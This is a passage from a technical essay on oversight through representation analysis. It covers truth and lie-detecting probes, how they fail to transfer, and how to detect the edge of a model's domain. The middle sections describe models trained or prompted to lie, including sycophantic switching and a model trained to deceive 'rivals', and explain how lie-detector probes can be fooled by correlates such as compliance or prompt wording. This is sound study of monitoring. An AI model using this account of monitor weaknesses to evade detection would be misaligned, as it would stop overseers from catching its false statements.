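All the measures so far reduce a comparison to one number, or to a few dozen dimensions that researchers must then label. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) start from a hierarchy of concepts that people have already written down, such as a dictionary's classification of words or a medical list of diseases. They compare this hierarchy with a model's uncertainty, assuming that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar.

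For each input, they add up the model's label probabilities at each level of the hierarchy. Suppose a classifier is shown a picture of a rose and gives 50% to "rose", 40% to "tulip" and 10% to "bicycle". One level up, this becomes 90% for "flower" and 10% for "vehicle", and its uncertainty falls from 1.36 bits to 0.47. If a second classifier gave the 40% to "lobster" instead, perhaps because both are red, moving up a level would not reduce its uncertainty at all. Both classifiers give the same top answer with the same confidence, but only the first one's confusion fits the human category "flower".

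The researchers call this reduction in confusion *abstraction match*. They also measure how often a model confuses two particular concepts, and whether its outputs fit one level or branch of the hierarchy better than another. When they tested an image classifier on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups, most of its mistakes did not follow the hierarchy. It had learned to separate images by visual features such as colour, whereas people had grouped the classes by biology and use.

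The method shows an overseer which concepts fail, and it uses the probabilities of wrong answers, which accuracy ignores. But it relies only on the model's outputs, which Boggust and colleagues describe as a proxy for its representations, so a model could have a human concept of "flower" that its mistakes don't reveal.

The hierarchy is also a proxy. Four medical experts used the method to examine MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, and found that its labels didn't always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some of the discrepancies pointed to known problems in the classification, a few of which the organization has since addressed. When a model departs from such a hierarchy, the overseer has to consider whether the hierarchy is wrong.

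### What a high similarity score supports

The best case for similarity scores comes from Almudévar and Ortega, who tested how well these scores track the information that two representations share in a usable form. For each pair of layers, they found the rotation and rescaling that best reconstructed one representation from the other, and recorded the fraction of variance it explained. Across pairs of fully connected networks, CKA accounted for 94% of the variation in this fraction, RSA for 91%, and SVCCA, a relative of CCA, for 65%. As the fraction approached 100%, so did the chance that a stitch would keep at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy, though many stitches also worked at low similarity.

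These results are good evidence that the scores measure something real, at least for small image classifiers. But a high score doesn't guarantee that two systems share any particular concept, because the features that differ most among the items account for most of the variance. In the four-film example, a linear map reconstructs all of system B from system A, but a map from B to A recovers only 80% of the variance and misses the 20% that represents the collapsed lung. An overseer who reports only how well the model's representation predicts the human one would at least learn that something is missing, which they couldn't tell from an RSA score of 1.

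The choice of items matters as much as the choice of measure. If 7% of the chest X-rays in a sample show a collapsed lung, only about 13% of all pairs differ in that respect, and the other 87% could produce a high score even if the AI doesn't represent the difference. THINGS contains no chest X-rays, so a high score on it is no evidence about them.

An overseer can reduce both problems by choosing items from D that differ mainly in the concept of interest. For example, the overseer could show radiologists films of three patients of the same age, none with a drain, where two films show a collapsed lung and one doesn't. If the model's representations single out the same film as the radiologists across many such triplets, age and drains are unlikely to explain the match. But this tests only one concept, and a probe trained to detect that concept can test it more directly.

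## Evidence from probes moved to new kinds of data

Similarity scores summarize a whole representation, but premise 3 is about a single concept. The overseer has to find the model's counterpart to that concept and read its value, usually with a linear probe. A probe can work well on data like its training data and fail elsewhere, so researchers train it on one kind of data and test it on another. They have done this most often for truth, because a probe that could detect when a language model is stating a falsehood would be a useful lie detector.

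### Training a probe and checking its score

To build a truth probe, we collect statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. For statement $i$ we record one layer's representation $h_i$, usually at the last token, where the model can draw on everything before it. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The probe's score is $\theta \cdot h + b$, and training chooses the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

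$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. The second term penalizes large weights. Researchers call $\theta$ a "truth direction" because moving a representation along it raises the score.

We need several checks before we can learn much about a model from a probe's good score. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognize correct answers to medical exam questions. They kept the right and wrong answers to each question together in either the training or the test data, so that the probe couldn't benefit from having seen the question. They also retrained the probe on shuffled labels, and its average AUROC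 fell to 0.488, about the same as guessing. Finally, they asked each model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". On the two larger models this worked as well as the probe, so the probe would mainly be useful where the overseer doesn't trust the model's own answer.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input, such as its wording, predict the label. The ceiling is the best score any predictor could get from the full input. No probe can beat it, because the network computes its representations from that input. If the probe scores $R$, the floor is $F$ and the ceiling is $C$, the probe has achieved a share $(R-F)/(C-F)$ of the possible improvement over the floor.

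One of Garg's experiments shows why the ceiling and floor matter when a probe is moved to new data. A small network learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and a probe read an intermediate quantity from its representations. On a new kind of data, the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, compared with 78% before. The new data contained less information, and the network represented it about as well as before. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, including one on truth, and found that the input text alone largely explains some of their claims, while others hold up.

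### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each kind of training data and a column for each kind of test data. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and the rest of its row shows how well it does on other kinds. An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5, because the probe still separates the cases but ranks them in the wrong order, which is often a clue to what it was detecting. An overseer can use each row to see where that probe is safe to use.

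Early results were mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) recounts that Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures, while Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues then proposed that there are two directions, one that tracks truth however the statement is worded and another that reverses when the statement contains a "not".

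Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. It had apparently learned something like "these two names go together", which makes the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" look false. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data handled negation well. The layer that Bürger and colleagues studied was in between, where the two directions accounted for about equal shares of the variation related to truth. An overseer could not have told which of these layers to use from a probe's score on its own kind of data.

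### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They had three language models answer questions from seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset they trained a probe to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. (This is not quite the same concept as the truth of a statement that the model reads.)

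Probes for three sets of factual questions worked fairly well on each other's data. In most other pairings, a probe did much worse than one trained on the task being tested, and the biology and mathematics probes showed little transfer to or from other tasks. The probes' directions also differed, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) mostly below 0.5. Among probes trained to use as few of the representation's 3,584 numbers as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

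Even with more varied training data, probes trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Building each task's direction as a weighted sum of the other six also fell short, as did a more complex network with 16 specialized probes.

They also tested whether a more cautious threshold could make up for poor transfer. The aim was to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a task the probe had not seen. The ordinary threshold accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in about a fifth of the runs. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it recognized only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary threshold.

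A single probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well on each task as that task's own probe. This fits less neatly with the conclusion that the model has several irreconcilable geometries of truth. Azizian and colleagues point out that adding the seven separate probes together worked about equally well, which suggests how one probe can work on all the tasks. If representations of mathematics answers vary along $\theta_1$ but hardly along $\theta_2$, and biology answers do the opposite, then $\theta_1+\theta_2$ works on both. The sum is a single direction, but it needn't correspond to any single concept, and it gives no reason to expect success on an eighth task.

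### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have both a general truth direction and many specific ones. They made datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", for instance, is true in fiction. They then added two kinds of lying:

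- *Sycophantic lying.* The model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, first answered a science question. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. If it switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted that as a lie.
- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements now went against what the user had asked for, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies.

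Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data, but they scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, little better than guessing. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

The score of 0.28 partly reflects the labels, because the "honest" statements in that probe's training data were the false ones. A probe that had learned literal truth in reverse would have scored close to 0 on ordinary statements. One that had learned whether a statement fits the user's request would have scored close to 1, since ordinary prompts ask for true statements. The score suggests that this probe learned a mixture of the two, closer to reversed truth.

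A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of data often fails to find it. However, the combined training data included both kinds of lying, so this test differs from the one in which Azizian and colleagues left a task out. The combined probe also has to give true statements a high score after an ordinary prompt and a low score after the instruction to be dishonest, so it must be tracking something closer to "an honest reply to this request" than to literal truth. An overseer who wants to catch false statements regardless of what the user asked for needs a different probe.

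The study also casts doubt on perpendicular directions as evidence for separate concepts. Suppose two numbers in a representation are always equal, and one probe reads the first while another reads the second. Their directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so their cosine similarity is zero, but they give the same score to every input. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

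$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and in the example it equals 1. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The case for separate geometries therefore has to rest on the failed transfers, since the low cosine similarities add little evidence. Using the correlation doesn't save the overseer any work, because training the second probe takes labelled examples of the new kind of data, which the overseer could use to measure transfer directly.

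Ying and colleagues looked for specific directions by first erasing the general ones. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, replacing each $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)v$ removes everything a linear probe could read along $v$. They repeatedly trained a probe on all the kinds of data and erased its direction. The first five directions each worked across all the kinds. After erasing the general directions, they still found others that were accurate on one kind of truth and close to chance on the rest. The model therefore holds information about truth in both general and specific forms, and a probe trained on one kind of data can pick up any mixture of them.

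The balance between these forms can change when a developer trains the model further, as in post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, probes for ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why assistants flatter their users more, but the link is speculative. In the Qwen models, the shift appeared only when they penalized large weights more heavily. A transfer table for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

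### Medical questions in other words and from other exams

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the topic, the style and the way people wrote the wrong answers may all have changed. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and had a language model rewrite each question and answer in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on the other styles and on two other exam collections.

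| Test data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.78 |
| MedQA, as a patient would write | 0.73 |
| MedQA, colloquial | 0.70 |
| MedQA, clinical note | 0.63 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 |

The probe's performance dropped by only 0.03 on medical specialties it hadn't seen. It dropped by an average of about 0.10 when the style changed, which the researchers describe as largely robust, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. But the figure for style is somewhat understated in this comparison, because the researchers used whichever layer did best on each style, while for the other exams they kept the layer that did best on textbook questions. When they chose the layer on textbook questions alone, the average drop for style was 0.16, larger than the drop of 0.12 on MMLU-medical.

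The MedMCQA result is the hardest to explain. Rewriting the questions as MedQA-style cases, with the answers unchanged, left the AUROC at 0.56. When the language model rewrote the answers too, the AUROC rose to about 0.73. Mishra and colleagues think the cause is probably how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers. The probe may also partly detect how the rewriting model phrases wrong answers, since that model also wrote the training data.

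The evidence on negation is mixed. Mishra and colleagues manually examined the probe's most confident errors for one model. Of the 32 errors they classified, 7 were correct statements that the probe rejected because they contained a "not". This shows that the problem occurs, but not how often. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negation had no effect on the probes' scores, although the scores mostly fell when rewording made statements less familiar to the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, and the layer probably matters too.

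Even when a probe still ranks answers well on new data, the best threshold may change. For Llama-3-8B, the best cut-off for calling an answer correct was a probe output of 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patients' questions and 0.04 on colloquial ones. AUROC doesn't reflect these shifts because it depends only on the order of the scores. A hospital that used textbook questions to set the threshold for an alarm would get very different results on patients' messages, so a table of transfer results for a probe in use should also report error rates at a fixed threshold.

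### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a probe fails on a new kind of data, the overseer should first train another probe on that data. If the new probe also fails, the representation may not contain the concept for that data, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. If the new probe works, there are three main explanations for the original failure, and different experiments can help test each.

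| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data were too narrow | Train on many varied kinds of data, but leave out the new kind | The probe now works on the new kind |
| The probe learned a correlate of the concept | Test on data where the concept and the suspected correlate disagree | The probe follows the correlate, and its score drops below 0.5 |
| The model has several concepts | Run both experiments above | Varied data don't help, and no known correlate accounts for the failure |

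There is some evidence that probes often transfer poorly because their training data are too narrow. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data after training on one dataset, but transferred well after training on more than 40. The leave-one-out test by Azizian and colleagues used only six tasks, so the probes that failed it might transfer better with broader training. But broader training can help only if the model has a general direction for the probe to find, and the gains have varied between models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that joint training improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points on two question sets in three modern models, but by no more than about 5 points in the much older GPT-2 models.

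A correlate is harder to rule out because it can produce excellent transfer. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained probes to detect lies in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma cautions that the probe may have detected the prompt instead of the lie. It scored at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, as we would expect if it was detecting surface wording. The prompts differed in this way in all three subjects, so testing transfer between subjects couldn't distinguish these explanations.

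A probe that scores well on one set of questions can fail when the questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that honesty directions in five models scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that sometimes no amount of training data of one kind can settle what a probe reads. In a simple game, a prompt tells a model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. When it talks to an ally, the true value and the answer it is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be reading either one. Jayabahu trained a Gemma model until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe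 trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 with rivals, which could easily look as if the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same representations. (It had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the value, it may just be reading a copy of the input.)

In the same game, two probes for a Llama model were both perfectly accurate with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. An overseer who only had data on allies could not have told which probe to trust. Similarly, if every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a training set also showed a chest drain, a million more X-rays of the same kind wouldn't show whether a probe detects the collapsed lung or the drain.

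The direct way to find out whether a probe is tracking a correlate of truth is to test it on data where the correlate and the truth conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for several possible correlates, including compliance with instructions. In one test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the probes from earlier work scored below 0.4 on this test, so they mostly ranked the compliant falsehoods above the truths. The remaining probe gave inverted results on other tests.

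The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the easier version, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the lies from the character, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. In the harder version, the true answers and the lies both came after the character's prompt. The table shows results for three probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

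| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements and instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe by adding questions for which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. In those examples the false answer was the compliant one and also the one the model was more likely to give, so neither property could stand in for truth. The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to remove that correlate. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters.

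In a narrow dataset, a probe that detects a correlate of a concept can look like one that detects the concept itself. Adding data helps only if the new examples include cases where the concept and the correlate differ. If every true answer in forty datasets is also the compliant one, those datasets can't show whether the probe detects truth or compliance.

The claim that a model has several concepts of truth is the hardest to establish, because it depends on ruling out the alternatives. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for correlates, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other correlate was presumably responsible, but nobody has identified it. An overseer can still use separate probes for separate kinds of data if they can reliably tell which kind a new case belongs to.

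### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe shows that information is present in a representation, but the later layers may not use it. A chest X-ray usually has a letter marking the patient's left or right side, and a probe might be able to read that letter from a network whose diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

Researchers test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found by changing the representation and observing what the model does. The simplest intervention, called steering, replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the model uses $v$ as its concept of truth, steering towards "true" should make it more likely to give correct answers.

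Ying and colleagues tried this on 1,024 factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the correct answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type. Most of the directions for specific kinds of truth raised this ratio, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also note that the test used only factual questions, while the general direction includes variation related to sycophancy.

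Nyoma's lie direction could be read but not used for steering. Adding it to an honest answer produced incoherent text instead of a lie in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lie never produced the true answer. Failures like this are weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a large push can produce a representation unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Successful steering isn't conclusive either, because pushing along a correlate such as compliance could also change the answers.

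Premise 3 only requires the overseer to read the concept, so a direction that the model doesn't use could still support an alarm. It couldn't support the stronger match in which human and model concepts respond alike to interventions. It is also a less secure basis for an alarm because the model's answers don't depend on it, so further training can change what it represents without affecting the model's performance. The overseer would find out only by repeating the transfer test.

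## Finding where the domain ends

A probe that works on one kind of data can fail on another, so someone has to decide which kind each new case is. Premise 4 is that the case at hand lies in D and that the overseer can tell. Telling whether a case lies in D is hard partly because D can end in more than one place.

### Three edges that need not coincide

"The edge of the domain" could mean any of the following:

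1. *The edge of the test data.* Beyond it, nobody has compared the human's predictions with the model's.
2. *The edge of agreement.* Beyond it, the predictions differ by more than the tolerance.
3. *The edge of translation.* Beyond it, no function of the model's latents gives the human concept, even if the predictions still agree.

The cases on which people and a model agree may not match the cases on which they were compared. Suppose a hospital has compared its doctors with a model on chest X-rays of adults. The doctors and the model might still agree about 15-year-olds and start to differ only about infants. They might also disagree about adults with some rare lung disease, which the comparison would miss if the sample had too few of these patients.

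It is harder to see where translation fails. Suppose the observable is what the radiologist's report mentions, as in the NIH dataset, and this hospital's reports nearly always mention a collapsed lung when the patient has a chest drain, even if the lung has re-expanded. For any film with a drain, the doctor and the model both give a 95% probability that the report will mention a collapse. The doctor also knows which of these lungs are still collapsed. If the model detects only the drain, its latent has the same value for all of them, and nobody can recover the doctor's concept of a collapsed lung from it. Comparing the doctor's and the model's predictions about the report would not reveal this.

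Where Wentworth and Lorell's conditions hold, exact agreement guarantees a translation, so this can't happen. The redundancy condition fails here because you can't tell from the report whether the lung is collapsed. An overseer who hasn't checked the conditions has to look for all three edges of the domain and stop at whichever comes first.

### How chemists state a model's domain

Chemical regulators' rules have included a version of premise 4 for two decades. Chemists use models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Under principles agreed at the OECD (2004), an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, a QSAR submitted to a regulator should come with a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation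 of the mechanism. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the domain as the range of structures and responses for which the model's predictions have a given reliability. Like D, this domain depends on a tolerance, and a narrower domain generally allows better performance.

A common way to compute the domain uses *leverage*. The chemist describes each of $n$ training compounds by $K$ numbers, such as its weight and solubility, and puts them in a table $X$ with one row per compound and an added column of ones. The leverage of a new compound with row $x$ is

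$$h = x\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x^\top,$$

as *Linear Residual Network Modeling for Anti-HIV-1 Activity Prediction* explains. It is large when the compound is far from the centre of the training data, especially in a direction in which the training compounds hardly vary. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* puts the cut-off at $2.5(K+1)/n$. With 4 numbers per compound and 100 compounds, that is 0.125, or 2.5 times the average leverage of the training compounds.

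Other methods compare a compound only with its nearest neighbours. One predictor in *Prediction of Acute Mammalian Toxicity Using QSAR Methods* averages the toxicity of the three most similar known chemicals, and makes no prediction unless all three have a similarity above 0.5. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, set thresholds that account for how the training data are distributed. The software described in *GenoITS* runs four tests and accepts a compound that passes any one. This rule is lenient, because if each test wrongly admitted 10% of compounds outside the domain, and the tests erred independently, the rule would admit 34%.

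Under the OECD framework, assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain, unless nobody can run an experiment and the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the boundary, they should check the prediction's reliability further. The framework also warns that a model that searches molecules for dangerous fragments may predict "no effect" just because it was never trained on the relevant fragment. An overseer should be similarly careful with a probe's low score, which could mean that the concept is absent or that the case is unfamiliar.

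Practice does not always match the rules. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 models of thyroid disruption, about 37% of those it covered, had no explicitly defined domain. There is also no universally accepted way to define one. In *Applicability domain*, Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) argued that the variety of methods confuses users, and proposed assessing confidence in the model, the prediction and the decision separately.

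A hospital could define the domain D by conditions staff can check, such as the patient's age, the type of X-ray machine and the absence of a drain. These conditions catch only the differences somebody thought to list. Chemists can describe a molecule with a list of numbers they believe matter for toxicity. Nobody has such a list for the pixels of an X-ray, so researchers usually measure distance in the network's own representation.

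### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One standard method finds the centre of each class in a layer's representation and measures how far a new input is from the nearest centre, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. With a single centre, this measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, can be computed from leverage, and vice versa. A second method flags an input if the network's highest class probability is low. A third trains a model to estimate the density of the known data and flags inputs where the estimate is low.

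Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that all three measure something other than unfamiliarity. A network learns the features that separate its training classes and may ignore features that would distinguish a new class. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

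A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is inside D. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, and confidence-based methods still accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. If a hospital got similar results on 100,000 films, 1% of them outside D, it would wrongly flag about 4,950 films and catch fewer than 400 of the 1,000 that were outside D. Confidence also drops for familiar images that are ambiguous, such as photographs containing several objects.

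The density method has a less obvious flaw. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, with the same spread. An accurate density model gives low density to values far from 0, so it flags −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank the values better. A good description of D therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector, because the best detector also depends on what lies outside D.

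Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but detection improves slowly with size. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate the best that any detector could do with a given representation. Even with the largest model they tested, these classifiers had an error of over 5% on a hard comparison, and practical detectors did worse. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection in most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

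That last result matters because an overseer doesn't want to reject every unusual input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that changes in an image's appearance range from harmless noise to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. According to *OODBench* (2026), the field has been moving from detecting new categories towards detecting inputs that a model gets wrong, which is closer to finding where agreement ends. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 29 test datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some changes, such as artificial image corruption, but weren't reliable across complex real-world changes.

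*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that even extremely different data can be hard for some detectors to catch, and that developers tuned most detectors on everyday photographs.

### When detection is learnable at all

An overseer who has many cases from D can control false alarms by setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of familiar cases exceed it. The overseer can't control the number of missed cases from outside D in the same way, because they have no examples of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gave the first general theory of this problem and concluded that there may be no single method that works in every scenario.

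Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identified assumptions under which OOD detection is possible. In their setup, a learner sees only familiar examples and must produce a rule that separates them from unfamiliar ones. They distinguish between a guarantee that the learner will reach a given accuracy after a number of examples that can be known in advance, and a weaker guarantee that it will reach that accuracy eventually.

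| Assumption about familiar cases and outsiders | Eventual success | Number of examples known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and either kind has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
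| The same, and familiar cases have a density | Yes | No |

In the first row, no amount of data is enough, even though familiar cases and outsiders never overlap. This is because any finite sample fits infinitely many arrangements, including one where outsiders fill the space between the points seen so far.

A known minimum distance $\tau$ solves this. We can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around every familiar example and accept only new cases that fall inside a ball. No case from outside D will be accepted, and with enough examples the balls will cover nearly all of D. But the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing a unit cube into cells a tenth as wide takes 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten.

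Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. An overseer would need a reason to think that a particular D has them. A small drain half hidden in the corner of a film changes few pixels, so films with and without one have hardly any gap between them. The network's representation might still have a gap, but only if the network registers the drain.

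### Models that agree on known data and differ elsewhere

We can also look for where agreement ends without measuring distance. Suppose the doctor and the model both fit the known data. If *every* predictor that fits those data gives the same answer on a new film, the doctor and the model must agree on it. If some of those predictors give different answers, the doctor and the model might disagree.

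*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) turned this idea into a training method called DivDis, which trains several classifiers that share most of a network. All of them must fit the labelled data, but training also rewards statistically independent answers on a second, unlabelled collection. If drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in the labelled films, one classifier might learn to detect the collapsed lung and another the drain. A person then labels some of the films on which the classifiers differ most, and keeps the classifier that does best on them.

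The unlabelled collection has to contain films that show one feature without the other, or there will be no disagreement to find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the performance of DivDis and a similar method depended heavily on how common such examples were in the unlabelled data, and that neither method was best in all cases.

A more recent method, D3M, uses disagreement as an alarm for a model already in use. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give the network a last layer that has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed ones. The alarm works as follows:

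1. Take a batch of familiar cases and draw many alternative sets of predictions from the last layer.
2. Record the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the main predictions.
3. Repeat this for many batches, to learn how high the rate normally gets.
4. Do the same for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

The alarm goes off about 10% of the time when nothing has changed. With batches of 50 new cases, it detected 99% of shifts to tissue slides from another hospital, 74% of shifts to a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and 69% of shifts to heart patients at other hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates fell to 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart results varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the photographs and heart patients with batches of 50, but it has to keep the original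 training data and retrain during use.

On hospital records, a model trained on patients from before 2018 stayed accurate on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got worse as the share of other age groups rose, and D3M detected this.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealized version, assuming that the correct answer for any given input doesn't change over time. Under that assumption, real deterioration always shows up as possible disagreement. The converse, that disagreement implies deterioration, is less secure. Their proof of it requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But the probability of any event, including disagreement between two fixed predictors, can't change by more than that distance, so the condition is essentially never met. This matters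 less for premise 4 than for a hospital manager who wants to avoid needless retraining, since an overseer would want to hear about possible disagreement anyway.

The alarm covers a batch, so it doesn't identify the patient whose film is outside D. It also works only if the alternative predictors are flexible enough to disagree. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes that disagreement is an unreliable signal for groups of decision trees because the trees can't adapt enough to show what they could have learned. All these methods compare predictions, so none can detect a concept that stops translating while the predictions still agree.

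### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reviews the standard version, which could work like this in a hospital:

1. Collect 99 films with the doctor's answer for each.
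2. Score each film by how little probability the model gave to the doctor's answer.
3. Take the 90th lowest score as the threshold.
4. For a new film, list every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the list has exactly one answer, use it. Otherwise, send the film to the doctor.

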